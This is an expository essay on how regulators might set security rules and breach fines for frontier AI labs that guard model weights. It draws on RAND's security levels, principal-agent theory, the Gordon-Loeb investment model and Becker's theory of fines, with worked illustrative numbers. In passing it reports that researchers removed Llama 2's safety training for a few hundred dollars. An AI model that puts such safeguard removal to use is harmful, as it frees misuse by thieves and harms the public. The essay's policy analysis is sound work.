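# Regulating AI labs' security when the regulator cannot observe their effort

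## Why a regulator cannot see how hard a lab works on security

Frontier AI labs, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, train the most capable AI models. Governments in Europe and the United States have begun to set rules for how these companies protect their models from theft. Regulators want labs to take care, but this requires money and time, and outsiders can see little of the effort. Successful thefts are rare and many go unnoticed, so a careful lab and a careless one can look the same for years. Economists have long studied this problem in insurance and employment.

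Security effort means everything a lab spends or gives up to prevent intrusion and theft, including money, staff attention, and research speed lost to precautions. The lost speed matters a good deal for what a regulator can measure.

### What the labs protect, and from whom

A lab's most important asset is its model weights, the learned numbers that make up an AI model. The American research organisation RAND (2024) explains that a thief who has the weights does not need the training data, algorithmic improvements or very large amount of computing required to build a frontier model from scratch. Reported training costs were $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. The thief still needs the architecture, the structure that the numbers fit into, but may be able to infer it from the weights. Running the model also takes computers, but RAND put the cost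 in 2024 at under half a cent for every 750 words or so.

Labs hold other things worth stealing, including source code, research ideas and models that no outsider has used. In August 2026 Anthropic described a "Model 2" that its staff used heavily for coding and generating data, and that it had no plans to release (Axios, *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"*, 2026). A breach is an intrusion that steals or alters weights or other protected assets, whether or not anyone notices.

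Possible thieves range from amateurs to intelligence services and include employees, who may be spies or acting under threat. Foreign competitors have already shown interest. In September 2026 the NSA, CISA and the FBI said that AI companies based in China were copying American models by distillation, which means training a new model on the outputs of an existing one (Townsend, 2026, *US Agencies Warn China Is Systematically Extracting Frontier AI Capabilities*). Distillation requires no break-in, so it is not a breach. The copy is usually worse than the original, however, and someone who wants the original still has to steal it.

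Governments have reason not to leave security to a lab's owners, because the theft of a model can hurt people outside the lab. Labs train their public models to refuse dangerous requests, but a thief can remove that training. Jeffrey Ladish, in *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights* (2024), said that his research group had stripped the safety training from Meta's Llama 2 model for a few hundred dollars. Nobody can take back a stolen copy. RAND counted at least one, and arguably two, irreversible leaks of models that were among the most capable of their time, citing incidents involving Meta and the French company Mistral. Criminals or a hostile state could use a stolen model to carry out cyberattacks or build a biological weapon, and the people harmed would have no contract with the lab and no say in its security.

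Research findings can be as sensitive as model weights. On December 2, 2026, the NSA warned that undisclosed discoveries by leading AI companies threaten the encryption that protects other people's data, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026). The labs accept, at least in writing, that theft is a public matter. Anthropic (2026) classed the unauthorised copying of a powerful model's weights as a "critical safety incident" in its policy proposal, the *Advanced AI Framework*.

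### RAND's five security levels

RAND also developed the field's usual scale for rating a lab's defences. Its researchers interviewed 32 experts from government, the security industry and AI companies, sorted attackers into five groups by resources and skill, and defined five security levels by the attacks each can probably stop. The table paraphrases RAND's definitions of levels 3 to 5, which the 2026 essay *Closing the AI Security Gap* quotes, and Ladish's account of levels 1 and 2.

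| Level | What a lab at this level can probably stop | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Random attacks by individuals | A hobbyist trying common tricks |
| 2 | Most opportunistic attacks | Ransomware, mass phishing |
| 3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insider threats | Lapsus$, the group that stole data from the chipmaker Nvidia |
| 4 | Most standard operations by leading state hacking agencies | A capable state for which the lab is one target among hundreds |
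| 5 | Most top-priority operations by the best of those agencies | A capable state that wants this lab's weights above almost anything else |

In the most recent public assessment, from December 2026, security reviews put OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below level 3, according to a Financial Times report relayed in *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (Mehta, 2026). Defences at that level may hold against criminals but could fail against skilled hackers working for a government. Brianna Rosen, a former National Security Council official who has studied both companies' practices, told the Financial Times that neither is fully at level 3.

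Anthropic objected that RAND had made the assessments without access to its internal systems, Faisal reported. Yet in its August risk report, the company said that sophisticated insiders and state hackers who chain together previously unknown software flaws were outside the scope of its current safeguards, and that no frontier developer meets that standard. The dispute is therefore over how exactly anyone can rate a lab from outside, since there is little disagreement that the labs fall short of level 4.

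Older estimates are similar. In February 2024 Ladish, who had earlier worked on security at Anthropic, guessed that most labs were somewhere between levels 2 and 3. AI Frontiers' *The Hidden AI Frontier* (2025) noted that Google, in its documentation for Gemini 2.5, described its security as aligned with level 2. Because these are guesses and self-descriptions, a difference of half a level between 2024 and 2026 could easily come from a change of assessor rather than a change in security.

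Even a perfectly accurate rating would describe only a lab's defences. A regulator also needs to know how hard the lab is working to maintain them, because defences weaken as staff leave, software ages and attackers learn.

### Hidden action and hidden information

In this kind of relation, economists call the party that wants something done the principal, and the party whose choices determine whether it gets done the agent. When a shop owner employs a night watchman, the owner is the principal and the watchman is the agent. The owner does not know how good the watchman's hearing is, or whether he would stay calm during a burglary. This is hidden information, a fact about one party that is fixed before the dealings begin and that the other party cannot see. The owner also does not know whether the watchman walks his rounds at three in the morning or sleeps through them. This is hidden action,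 also called moral hazard, in which one party makes a choice that takes effort or money and affects another party who cannot observe it.

In AI security, the regulator is the principal and the lab is the agent. The lab's competence, including the talent of its security engineers and the soundness of systems it built years ago, is hidden information. Its daily diligence is hidden action. This includes whether somebody reads the alerts on a Sunday, whether a departing contractor loses access that afternoon or next month, and whether a manager lets a researcher skip a step before a deadline.

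The distinction between incompetence and lack of effort matters because a remedy for one may do nothing for the other. An examination before a lab trains its next model can separate competent labs from incompetent ones, but it gives them no reason to stay alert afterward. The threat of a fine does give them a continuing reason, but it cannot quickly turn a weak security team into a strong one, so a regulator who mistakes incompetence for laziness will keep raising penalties on people who are already doing their best.

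A lab's managers face a smaller version of the same problem. Miles Brundage pointed out in *Why I'm Not a Security Doomer* that employees resent even standard precautions such as company phones and two-factor authentication. The chief executive may sincerely want tight security and still not know who is getting around it. The effort a regulator wants to measure is therefore the sum of many small choices, some of which even the lab's leaders cannot see.

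### What a regulator can observe

A regulator can look at obvious indicators such as a lab's security budget, the size of its security team, its written policies, test results and the breaches it reports. Each is somewhat related to how hard the lab works on security, but can mislead.

Critics already judge labs by their security budgets. According to Faisal, Anne Neuberger, a former US deputy national security adviser, complained that the labs' spending on security does not match their own warnings about the dangers of AI. A tiny budget would be damning, but above some minimum the figure is hard to interpret. A lab can buy monitoring software and assign nobody to watch it. Accountants also have some choice in what they count as security spending, because the same engineers and servers often support both security and ordinary work.

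A bigger problem with the budget is that it doesn't show security efforts that require no purchase. Suppose a lab cuts the number of researchers who can open the files containing its weights from five hundred to fifty. This may make theft much harder without any spending, but it also slows the lab down. Brundage argued that security burdens AI companies more through slower work than through direct spending. Some employees contribute less when fewer of them can reach the weights, and fewer people look at each research problem when a lab splits up information about its algorithms. Mehta reported that Rosen made a similar point about isolating systems from outside networks and restricting what employees can see.

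Labs themselves do not know in advance how much productivity they will lose to stricter security. According to the October 2026 update of Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap*, the company built prototype environments with extreme security practices and ran its own workloads in them, largely to measure this loss. If a lab has to run an experiment to learn the figure, a regulator will not find it in the lab's accounts.

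Headcount has similar faults, although large changes in it do mean something. According to Ladish, Anthropic's security team grew from two part-time people in 2022 to a few dozen by early 2024, with another doubling planned. Two part-timers cannot defend a frontier lab, so the early figure was informative. The planned doubling is harder to interpret, because the new staff may be fixing vulnerabilities or filling in questionnaires, and the company they have to defend was also growing.

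A regulator can easily collect and compare written policies, but nearly every lab has one. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists the security of model weights as a common element of the policies published by twelve companies. Because careful and careless labs both publish such policies, a regulator cannot tell them apart by whether they have one. The details could distinguish them, but labs have a good reason to withhold those, since attackers read these documents too. Anthropic redacts the public version of its roadmap partly for this reason. Its main security goal is to complete "a strong majority" of a list of key improvements by July 2027. An outsider who cannot see the full list, or how the company weighs the items on it, has to take Anthropic's word for whether it met the goal.

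Penetration tests, in which friendly hackers try to break in and then explain how they did it, provide more direct evidence. In July 2026 the security startup Hacktron got into OpenAI by taking control of two employee accounts, as Harjas (2026) recounted in *The frontier labs are about to hand superintelligence to China*. A successful break-in proves that at least one way in was open. A failed attempt proves much less, because a small team with a few weeks has fewer means than an intelligence service with years, and because a lab that knows the date can tighten its security beforehand. It is also hard to infer effort from a successful break-in, since the hackers may have found a hole that the staff neglected, or one that the staff had worked on for months but lacked the skill to close.

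That leaves reported breaches, the measure closest to what the public cares about. The first problem is that breaches are rare. If, purely for illustration, the watchman's shop has a 1% chance of a burglary each year when he is careful and a 3% chance when he is careless, a quiet year is 99% likely with a careful watchman and 97% likely with a careless one. An owner who starts out thinking the two equally probable should be only 50.5% confident that the watchman is careful after one quiet year, and would need about 108 quiet years in a row to reach 90%. A burglary is much stronger evidence and should raise the owner's belief that the watchman was careless from 50% to 75%, but an owner who fires him on that evidence will be firing a careful man one time in four.

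Those figures assume that the owner always learns of a burglary. A lab may not notice that its weights have been stolen, because the thief copies them and leaves the originals in place. Ladish said that most attacks by states are never detected, inferring this from leaked NSA target lists, since most of the targets were never publicly identified as victims. Brundage likewise noted that the public might never find out about a hack, in which case the company faces no consequences for it. Whether a breach is discovered depends partly on luck. In April 2026 Anthropic learned from an outside tip that contractors at data-labelling firms had exploited a flaw to use models beyond their assigned work, including Mythos Preview, then among its most capable; the flaw had been open for several weeks, as The Next Web reported in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*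 (2026). Nobody took weights, and the company contained the problem within 90 minutes of hearing about it. Without the tip, the misuse might have gone undetected for longer.

Detecting breaches also takes effort. A lab that studies its logs closely will find intrusions that a negligent lab misses, so the more diligent lab may have more breaches to report, and any reporting requirement has to account for this.

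### Which measures belong in the scheme

Faced with a list of flawed measures, a regulator might pick the best one and drop the others. The economist Bengt Holmström showed in *Moral Hazard and Observability* (1979) why that would usually be a mistake. His informativeness principle holds that a measure belongs in the incentive scheme if it carries information about effort that the other measures lack. Let e be the lab's effort, x the measures that the regulator already uses, and y a candidate for inclusion. Then y belongs in the scheme if

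P(y | x, e) ≠ P(y | x, e′) for some effort levels e and e′.

Measuring y in addition to x helps if, among labs with the same x, the hard-working ones tend to differ from the lazy ones on y. This holds even if y is very noisy, though a noisy measure should get little weight. If the labs don't differ on y, then y only repeats x or adds chance, and tying penalties to it would make the lab's penalties depend more on luck without giving it more reason to work.

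Headcount fails this test if salaries make up nearly all of a security budget, because it then adds almost nothing to what the regulator learns from the budget. The number of employees who can copy the weights directly is much more informative. RAND observed that most uses of a model do not require free access to read its full weights, so a long access list is often a matter of convenience, and two labs with equal budgets can differ widely on it. Whistleblower reports should also pass, because employees can see whether anyone reads security alerts that arrive on a Sunday. *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025) includes such reports in its model of a government-enforced regime, along with inspections, incident reports and penetration tests by the government, and each of these covers something the others miss.

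The principle also allows the regulator to use measures that the lab cannot influence. Suppose attackers exploit a flaw in widely used software and get into five labs in one week. No lab caused the breaches at the other four, but those breaches make its own weaker evidence of neglect. A regulator who knows about them can set penalties that depend less on luck and more on carelessness.

Holmström's result assumes that the extra measure costs nothing to collect, but inspections cost money. It also treats effort as a single quantity. Holmström and Paul Milgrom dropped that assumption in a 1991 paper on agents with several tasks, and found that strong rewards for the tasks a principal can measure draw effort away from the ones it cannot. This is a serious worry for AI security, because a lab whose regulator checks only the security budget could buy more software and then loosen access to the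 weights to recover research time. The weights would be easier to steal even though the lab looked more secure to the regulator.

Three laws and a voluntary accord cover some of what labs show to outsiders. The EU AI Act requires makers of the most capable general-purpose models to secure them adequately, and a voluntary Code of Practice describes how to comply. The European Commission has been able to impose fines, up to a cap, since August 2026. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks, including how they secure unreleased weights, and to report critical safety incidents to the state. New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025 and effective January 1, 2027, places similar duties on large developers. Under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments that AI companies signed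 with President Trump on September 29, 2026, six companies have agreed to hire outside auditors by December 31, Reuters reported in December 2026.

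## Working out how much security a lab will buy and how much the public needs

Laws such as the EU AI Act require adequate security without specifying how much. A lab has its own reasons to guard its weights, since a competitor that obtained them could take its customers. To decide how much more security to require, a regulator needs to estimate how much the lab would buy on its own and how much it would buy if it also bore everyone else's losses from a breach. Economists usually start from a model that Lawrence Gordon and Martin Loeb of the University of Maryland published in 2002.

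### The Gordon-Loeb model

*The Economics of Information Security Investment* (Gordon and Loeb, 2002) models a firm deciding how much to spend on protecting one set of information for one period. The firm loses λ if a breach happens. The probability of an attack is t, and the probability that an attack succeeds if the firm adds no security is v, the firm's vulnerability. Because the firm cannot influence t, Gordon and Loeb combine it with the loss as L = tλ. A firm that spends nothing therefore expects to lose vL.

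Spending an amount z lowers the chance that an attack succeeds from v to S(z, v), the breach probability function. Gordon and Loeb made only a few assumptions about this function. If v is zero, the chance of a breach stays at zero whatever the firm spends. Otherwise, it starts at v with no spending, and each extra dollar reduces it by less than the dollar before. Enough spending can bring it as close to zero as the firm likes, but never to zero.

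The model's results depend mostly on the assumption of diminishing returns, which means that even the first dollar spent on security helps. Gordon and Loeb defended this by supposing that the firm already has a firewall and some technical staff, so spending nothing in their model means adding nothing to those basics.

The firm's net benefit from security is the expected loss it avoids, minus what it spends:

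[v − S(z, v)]L − z

This is largest where the last dollar spent saves exactly one dollar of expected loss. If S_z is the rate at which the breach probability changes with spending, the best amount z* satisfies

−S_z(z*, v) · L = 1.

Economists call this the first-order condition. *Investing in Cybersecurity* (2016), by Gordon, Loeb and Lei Zhou, advises managers to apply it by asking whether spending another $1 million on security would save the firm more than $1 million.

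An actual figure for z* requires a formula for S, and Gordon and Loeb worked with two families of them:

Class I: S(z, v) = v / (αz + 1)^β, with α > 0 and β ≥ 1

Class II: S(z, v) = v^(αz + 1), with α > 0

In both, a higher α means that money buys more protection, and in class I a higher β has the same effect. For class I the first-order condition has the solution

z* = [(vαβL)^(1/(β+1)) − 1] / α,

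and the firm spends nothing if vαβL is 1 or less. Spending rises with vulnerability. In class II it rises and then falls, because money achieves very little when v is close to 1. With α = 0.00001 and a potential loss of $400,000, a class II firm should spend nothing if its vulnerability is below about 0.1 or above about 0.7. A firm whose secrets are nearly indefensible does best, by its own accounts, to leave them undefended.

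Gordon and Loeb's best-known result is that, in both classes, the best amount to spend is never more than 1/e, or about 37%, of the expected loss vL. For class I, the largest possible share is (β/(β + 1))^(β+1), which is 25% when β = 1 and rises towards 1/e as β grows.

### What the example lab buys

Consider an invented lab, called the example lab from here on. Its numbers are illustrative, chosen for easy arithmetic and not estimated from any real company, and all amounts are in millions of dollars a year. It faces one attack a year, so t = 1. Its breach probability function belongs to class I, with v = 0.4, α = 0.02 and β = 1:

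S(z) = 0.4 / (1 + 0.02z)

A breach costs the lab 2,000 in lost business and lost lead (the private loss) and costs everyone else 30,000 (the external loss). The amount z covers all of the lab's security effort, including the cost of slower research.

The lab considers only its own loss of 2,000. Its first million of security spending reduces its expected loss by about 16 million, and each further million reduces it by less, at a rate of 16/(1 + 0.02z)². The lab stops spending at z = 150, where that rate falls to 1. It then has a 10% chance of a breach each year. Its spending is about 19% of the 800 it would expect to lose with no security, well under the ceiling.

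Under the same formula, a regulator who counts all 32,000 of harm would want the lab to spend more. When the lab stops, the next million would still prevent 16 million of expected harm, only 1 million of which would have fallen on the lab. Further spending prevents more expected harm than it costs until z reaches 750, where the chance of a breach is 2.5%.

| Example lab (illustrative, $ million a year) | No added security | What the lab buys | What the public needs |
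|---|---|---|---|
| Security effort | 0 | 150 | 750 |
| Chance of a breach | 40% | 10% | 2.5% |
| Expected private loss | 800 | 200 | 50 |
| Expected external loss | 12,000 | 3,000 | 750 |
| Total social cost | 12,800 | 3,350 | 1,550 |

Moving from the lab's choice to the public's saves 1,800 a year overall but raises the lab's own costs (security effort plus expected private loss) from 350 to 800. The lab is therefore 450 a year better off keeping to its own choice, even if it is careful and well informed. The White House's Council of Economic Advisers called this "rational underinvestment" in *The Cost of Malicious Cyber Activity to the U.S. Economy* (2018).

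The external loss here is 15 times the private loss, but the public needs only five times the security effort the lab will buy, because diminishing returns limit both amounts. With β = 1, the quantity 1 + 0.02z grows with the square root of the loss. Adding the external loss to the private loss makes the total 16 times as large, so 1 + 0.02z becomes four times as large.

In 2015, Gordon, Loeb, Lucyshyn and Zhou extended the original model by replacing the private loss with the sum of the private and external losses, L_P + L_E. The ceiling on socially worthwhile spending became (1/e) · v(L_P + L_E). Krutilla, Alexeev and colleagues (2021) report in *The Benefits and Costs of Cybersecurity Risk Reduction* that this ceiling exceeds the firm's own expected loss once the external loss is more than about 1.72 (e − 1) times the private one. Beyond that point, a regulator could reasonably require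 a firm to spend more on security than the firm itself expects to lose from a breach. For the example lab, the ceiling is about 4,700, nearly six times its own expected loss of 800. The socially optimal spending is only 750, so a regulator should not treat the ceiling as a target.

### When one lab's security depends on another's

The example lab defends itself alone, but real labs share contractors, software and cloud providers. If one lab vets a supplier badly, a thief may use that supplier to reach another lab that was careful. In *Interdependent Security* (2003), Kunreuther and Heal showed that this kind of exposure can make careful firms stop taking precautions.

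Kunreuther and Heal's main case was airline baggage. An airline can screen the bags its own passengers check in, but in practice it cannot screen bags that arrive from other airlines. The bomb that destroyed Pan Am flight 103 over Lockerbie in 1988 was in a bag checked in at Malta, and nobody inspected it when it changed planes at Frankfurt and London. In Kunreuther and Heal's example, each of two airlines has a 20% chance of losing 1,000 because of a bomb in its own bags, which it can remove by spending 185 on screening. Each also has a 10% chance of the same loss from the other's bags if the other does not screen. If one airline screens, screening saves the other 200, so it will screen too. If one does not screen, screening saves the other only 180, because 10% of the time a bomb from the first airline would cause the loss anyway. That is less than the 185 screening costs, so the other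 will not screen either. Each then expects to lose 280, when both could have been safe for 185 each.

Both outcomes are stable, since neither airline gains by changing its choice alone. The effect can be much stronger in a connected computer network, because one infected machine can reach all the others. Under Kunreuther and Heal's formula for that case, with the same probabilities, the most a machine's owner would pay for protection falls from 180 with one unprotected neighbour to about 77 with nine and about 1 with forty-nine.

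Frontier labs are few and do not share one network, so they are probably closer to the airlines. Suppose, again for illustration, that the example lab has a 20% chance each year of being breached through a supplier that another lab left exposed, no matter how much the example lab spends. Its own spending now matters only in the other 80% of cases, so its best choice falls from 150 to about 129. The best amount for the public also falls, to about 665. A regulator that looked at one lab at a time might accept the lower figure when it would do better to fix the weakness at the supplier.

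Lelarge (2012), in *Coordination in Network Security Games*, studied large networks in which nobody knows exactly how well others protect themselves, and found that firms always invest less than would be best for the group. In some networks, though not all, a firm's incentive to invest weakens as others become more secure, much as a person has less reason to get a vaccine when everyone nearby has had one. When attackers go for the easiest target, one lab's spending pushes thieves towards its neighbours, and labs may compete to avoid being the weakest.

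A few firms that invest early can sometimes lead the rest to invest, which is encouraging for a regulator. *You Only Die Once* (Heal and Kunreuther, 2003) gives conditions under which this happens among firms that differ from one another, with one firm's investment making the next firm's worthwhile. From here on, the example lab has its original numbers, with no supplier risk.

### Catastrophic losses

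Gordon and Loeb did not design their model for assets like frontier model weights. They assumed that the loss from a breach stays below some very large number, and said that the model does not cover "national/public assets" or losses that could be catastrophic. They excluded these because huge losses are hard to quantify and because the model treats decision-makers as risk-neutral, meaning that they care only about the average outcome.

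The second of these is a serious limitation for AI security. An external loss of 30,000 might mean that every theft does about that much damage, or that 99 out of 100 thefts do 10,000 each and the other does about 2 million ($2 trillion). The average is the same, so the model gives the same 750 of security effort in both cases. Most governments would pay much more to avoid the second case. Gordon and Loeb expected spending to rise with aversion to risk. If they are right, 750 is closer to a minimum than to a best estimate.

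This objection applies less to the lab's side of the calculation, because a large company can treat a loss of 2,000 as an ordinary business risk, the kind the model was built for. The estimate of how much security a lab will buy is therefore more reliable than the estimate of how much the public needs.

### Does the 37% ceiling hold?

If the 1/e rule held for every plausible breach probability function, a regulator could calculate an upper bound on a lab's security spending without knowing how much that spending reduces the chance of a breach. Knowing only that the example lab would expect to lose 800 with no added security, the regulator could conclude that the lab would never choose to spend more than about 294.

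Gordon and Loeb proved the rule only for their two classes. Lelarge and the mathematician Yuliy Baryshnikov each later extended it to any breach probability function that is log-convex, meaning that its logarithm falls quickly at first and then more slowly as spending rises. Lelarge gave a reason to expect this shape. Suppose a firm can buy several independent protections, each of which stops a fixed share of the attacks that get past the others. For example, a lock that stops half of all thieves and an alarm that stops half of the rest leave a quarter of the original risk. A sensible firm first buys the protections that give the largest percentage reduction per dollar, so the percentage reduction from each extra dollar shrinks as it spends more.

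His proof is short. Let S* be the breach probability at the best amount z*, and let u = z*/(S*L), the ratio of spending to the expected loss that remains. The first-order condition means that log S is falling at a rate of 1/(S*L) at that point. Under log-convexity it was falling at least that fast all the way from zero spending, so v ≥ S*e^u. Hence

z* = uS*L ≤ ue^(−u) · vL ≤ vL/e,

because ue^(−u) is never larger than 1/e.

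The rule fails for other shapes. In *On the Gordon&Loeb Model for Information Security Investment*, Willemson (2006) studied the family of functions S = v(1 − z/b)^k, in which a firm that spends b is completely safe. He found cases that meet all of Gordon and Loeb's original assumptions and in which the best amount to spend comes close to 50% of the expected loss. When he dropped a technical condition about smoothness, the share could approach 100%. In the limiting case, every dollar removes the same amount of risk. If complete safety costs 790 and the firm would otherwise expect to lose 800, each dollar spent prevents more than a dollar of expected loss, so the firm should buy all of the protection.

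It is reasonable to assume that protections are independent when the attackers are ordinary criminals, who try one thing after another and move on. The assumption looks doubtful for an intelligence service, because one overlooked route can make all the other protections useless.

### If half-measures achieve nothing

Spending on security may do little to stop a state until it passes a threshold. A lab that has locked down its office network but still lets hundreds of people copy the weights has made an intelligence service's work only slightly harder. The lab may need to close most of the routes to the weights at once to get much protection, and RAND's two highest security levels, which are meant for state attackers, require that kind of comprehensive effort.

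Hausken (2006), in *Returns to information security investment*, studied functions of this type, including an S-shaped one in which spending does little at first, then a great deal, then little again. With illustrative constants, a version for the example lab is

S(z) = 0.4 / [1 + 0.005(e^(0.01z) − 1)].

The lab starts from the same 40% risk and has the same losses as before, and only the effect of spending differs.

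| Security effort (illustrative, $ million a year) | Chance of a breach, original curve | Chance of a breach, threshold curve |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40% | 40% |
| 150 | 10% | 39% |
| 300 | 5.7% | 37% |
| 600 | 3.1% | 13% |
| 750 | 2.5% | 4.0% |
| 1,000 | 1.9% | 0.4% |

On the threshold curve, the lab adds no security because accepting the 40% risk costs it 800, while spending its best nonzero amount, about 706, would bring its total private cost to 823. The public would want it to spend about 1,013, so the gap in spending grows from 600 to more than 1,000.

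A small change in the lab's losses can close most of this gap. If a breach cost the lab 2,100 instead of 2,000, its best choice would jump from spending nothing to spending about 713, or 85% of its expected loss. Hausken's functions allow spending this far above 37% because they are not log-convex. Krutilla and colleagues report that with some of Hausken's functions, the best amount also jumps as a firm's vulnerability changes. A regulator facing this curve could therefore get a very large response by adding a modest fine to the lab's costs. But a rule that made the lab spend 300 would use up money and research time while reducing the risk by less than four percentage points.

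### If attackers respond

In the original model, the probability of an attack is fixed, no matter how well the firm defends itself. In *Attackers and Defenders in Cybersecurity and their Optimal Investment Decisions*, Ebel and Mitra (2023) let the attacker decide whether and how often to attack. The defender first sets s, the chance that a single attempt succeeds. The attacker sees s and makes as many attempts as are worthwhile, paying c for each and gaining G from a success. If s is no higher than 1 − e^(−c/G), even the first attempt isn't worth its cost, so the attacker stays away. Ebel and Mitra call the defender's spending needed to reach that point the price of deterrence.

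Their defender often does best by spending either enough to deter the attacker or nothing at all, though in some cases a moderate amount is best. A small change in the defender's initial vulnerability can change which of the three is best. In general, the defender should also spend more than it would under Gordon and Loeb's model.

As an illustration, we can use the example lab's original curve for s and a hypothetical criminal group that values the weights at 1,000 and spends 50 on each attempt. If the lab spends its usual 150, the group will make about seven attempts and has a 53% chance of getting in at least once. The lab can deter the group completely by spending 360, and its private loss of 2,000 gives it good reason to do so. The threat of repeated attempts therefore makes the lab more than double its spending, even without a regulator.

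A state might value the same weights at 10,000 and face the same cost per attempt. Deterring it would cost the lab about 3,960, nearly twice what the lab would lose in a breach. Spending half as much would still leave the state with about a 50% chance of success. The lab's cheapest option is therefore to add no security and accept an almost certain theft. The public, with 32,000 at stake, would want the lab to pay for deterrence.

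Ebel and Mitra assume an attacker who weighs costs against gains and knows how strong the defences are. This describes criminals better than governments, because an agency ordered to obtain a particular model may keep trying long after the likely gain stops justifying the effort. If so, deterring it would take even more security. The broad lesson probably still holds: a lab's own interest may lead it to buy enough security to stop thieves who want money, but nowhere near enough to stop a state.

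### Defences that last longer than a year

The model covers a single period and so assumes the lab buys all its security anew each year. Krutilla and colleagues extended it to defences that last and gradually wear out. In their version, a firm builds up a stock of software, equipment and trained staff until the last dollar added saves as much each year as it costs in interest and wear. If interest and wear together cost less each year than the stock is worth, the firm should have stronger defences than the one-period model implies.

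At illustrative rates of 10% for interest and 30% for wear, the example lab would hold a stock worth about 266 and replace 80 of it each year, and its breach risk would be 6.3%. If it replaced nothing for a year, the stock would shrink to about 186 and the risk would rise only to about 8.5%. The lab could save money immediately while the risk grew slowly, which makes this form of neglect hard for a regulator to catch.

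### The numbers nobody has measured

To apply any of these models to a real lab, a regulator needs to know how often capable attackers try, how likely they are to succeed, how much each increase in security effort lowers that chance, and how much a theft harms the lab and everyone else. Nobody has measured any of these for an AI company. The usual method would be to compare breaches at firms that spend different amounts on security, but there are only a few frontier labs, and many thefts by states probably go unnoticed.

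There is little evidence on the shape of the breach probability function, even for ordinary companies. *Extending the Gordon&Loeb Model for Information Security Investment* (2010), a later paper by Willemson, discusses a Japanese study of email viruses that favoured class II over class I. Willemson called the evidence remote because the researchers had compared only those two classes and other functions might fit better. In any case, one could infer little about an intelligence service from results about email viruses.

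The external loss may be the most uncertain number, since it depends on who steals the model and what they do with it. The next table varies only that loss, keeping the example lab's original breach curve and other numbers. The lab spends 150 in every row because it ignores external losses when deciding how much to spend.

| External loss (illustrative, $ million) | What the public needs | Chance of a breach at that level | Gap above the lab's 150 |
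|---|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | 266 | 6.3% | 116 |
| 10,000 | 440 | 4.1% | 290 |
| 30,000 | 750 | 2.5% | 600 |
| 100,000 | 1,378 | 1.4% | 1,228 |
| 300,000 | 2,408 | 0.8% | 2,258 |

The external loss grows a hundredfold from the first row to the last, but the security the public needs grows only about ninefold, so misjudging the loss raises the total social cost by less than the size of the error might suggest. Suppose the true external loss is 30,000. If a regulator believes it is 300,000, it will require the lab to spend 2,408, and the total social cost will be about 2,670. If it believes the loss is only 3,000, it will require 266, and the total will be about 2,290. Both totals are above the minimum of 1,550 but below the 3,350 that results from leaving the lab alone.

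That tolerance depends on the shape of the curve. If security against states has a threshold like the one above, a regulator that asks for 266 reduces the risk only from 40% to 37.5%. Before spending years refining its estimate of the harm from a theft, a regulator should probably find out whether moderate security helps at all against the attackers it fears most.

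## Testing whether fines for breaches can close the gap

The example lab, whose numbers are illustrative, spends $150 million a year on security when the public needs it to spend $750 million, because most of the harm from a breach falls on other people. An obvious remedy is an outcome-based penalty, which is a fine or an award of damages that the lab owes because a breach happened. If the penalty makes the lab expect to pay for everyone else's losses as well as its own, the lab has reason to spend what the public needs. This can work even when the regulator cannot observe the lab's effort, but the regulator has to learn of the breach and the lab has to be able to pay.

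### Why the fine must exceed the harm

The theory goes back to *Crime and Punishment* (Becker 1974, first published in 1968), which treats offenders as ordinary decision-makers who weigh what they gain from an offence against the punishment they expect. If the state could catch every offender at no cost, the best fine would equal the harm that one more offence does to everyone else. If catching offenders costs money, the fine should cover that cost too. Becker preferred fines to prison wherever they are feasible, because a fine only moves money from one party to another, while prison requires paying guards and takes up the prisoner's time.

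A regulator that misses some breaches has to charge more for the ones it catches. Let d be the detection probability, the chance that someone notices a breach, traces it to the lab and brings it to the regulator's attention. Let F be the fine. In the notation of the Gordon-Loeb model, the lab chooses its security effort z to minimise

z + S(z)(L_P + dF),

while the public wants it to minimise

z + S(z)(L_P + L_E).

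The two problems are identical when dF = L_E. This gives the rule that economists associate with Becker:

F = L_E / d.

For the example lab, the external loss is $30 billion. If d is 0.2 (also illustrative), the fine has to be $150 billion. The lab would then spend the full $750 million, its chance of a breach would fall to 2.5% a year, and it would pay the fine about once in 200 years. The fine would cost it an average of $750 million a year, which equals the harm it would still be expected to cause.

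The next table shows how the fine changes with the detection probability. It also shows what the lab would do if the law capped the fine at $2 billion.

| Detection probability (illustrative) | Fine needed | Lab's security effort with a $2 billion cap | Chance of a breach with the cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | $600 billion | $155 million | 9.8% |
| 20% | $150 billion | $169 million | 9.1% |
| 50% | $60 billion | $195 million | 8.2% |
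| 100% | $30 billion | $233 million | 7.1% |

If the regulator has a 20% chance of detecting a breach, the capped fine adds only $400 million to the lab's expected cost of a breach. The lab's security spending rises from $150 million to about $169 million, which closes roughly 3% of the gap. Even if the regulator caught every breach, the cap would keep spending below a third of what the public needs.

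Becker noticed that his theory favours combining a tiny chance of detection with a huge fine, because detection costs the state money and raising a fine costs it almost nothing. This can work for parking offences, where most drivers could still pay a fine a hundred times larger. But the harm from a stolen frontier model may already be in the tens of billions of dollars, so multiplying it soon produces fines that no lab could pay. A regulator of AI labs therefore has to put much more of its effort into detection than Becker's theory suggests.

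The regulator also has to know d, which means estimating how many breaches it never hears about. Suppose it sets the fine at $150 billion because it thinks d is 0.2. If the true figure is 0.05, the example lab will spend about $386 million, around half of what the public needs. If the true figure is 0.5, the lab will spend about $1.19 billion, which is far too much. I doubt anyone could use the number of reported thefts to tell which figure is right, because in most years that number would be zero in all three cases.

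### What existing laws allow

A $2 billion cap is close to the most a large lab could owe under current law. The EU AI Act lets the European Commission fine makers of general-purpose models up to 3% of their worldwide turnover in the previous financial year, or €15 million if that is higher. Anthropic took in $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to a securities filing that Fortune reported in November. At that pace, its annual revenue would be $68 billion and the maximum fine would be about $2 billion.

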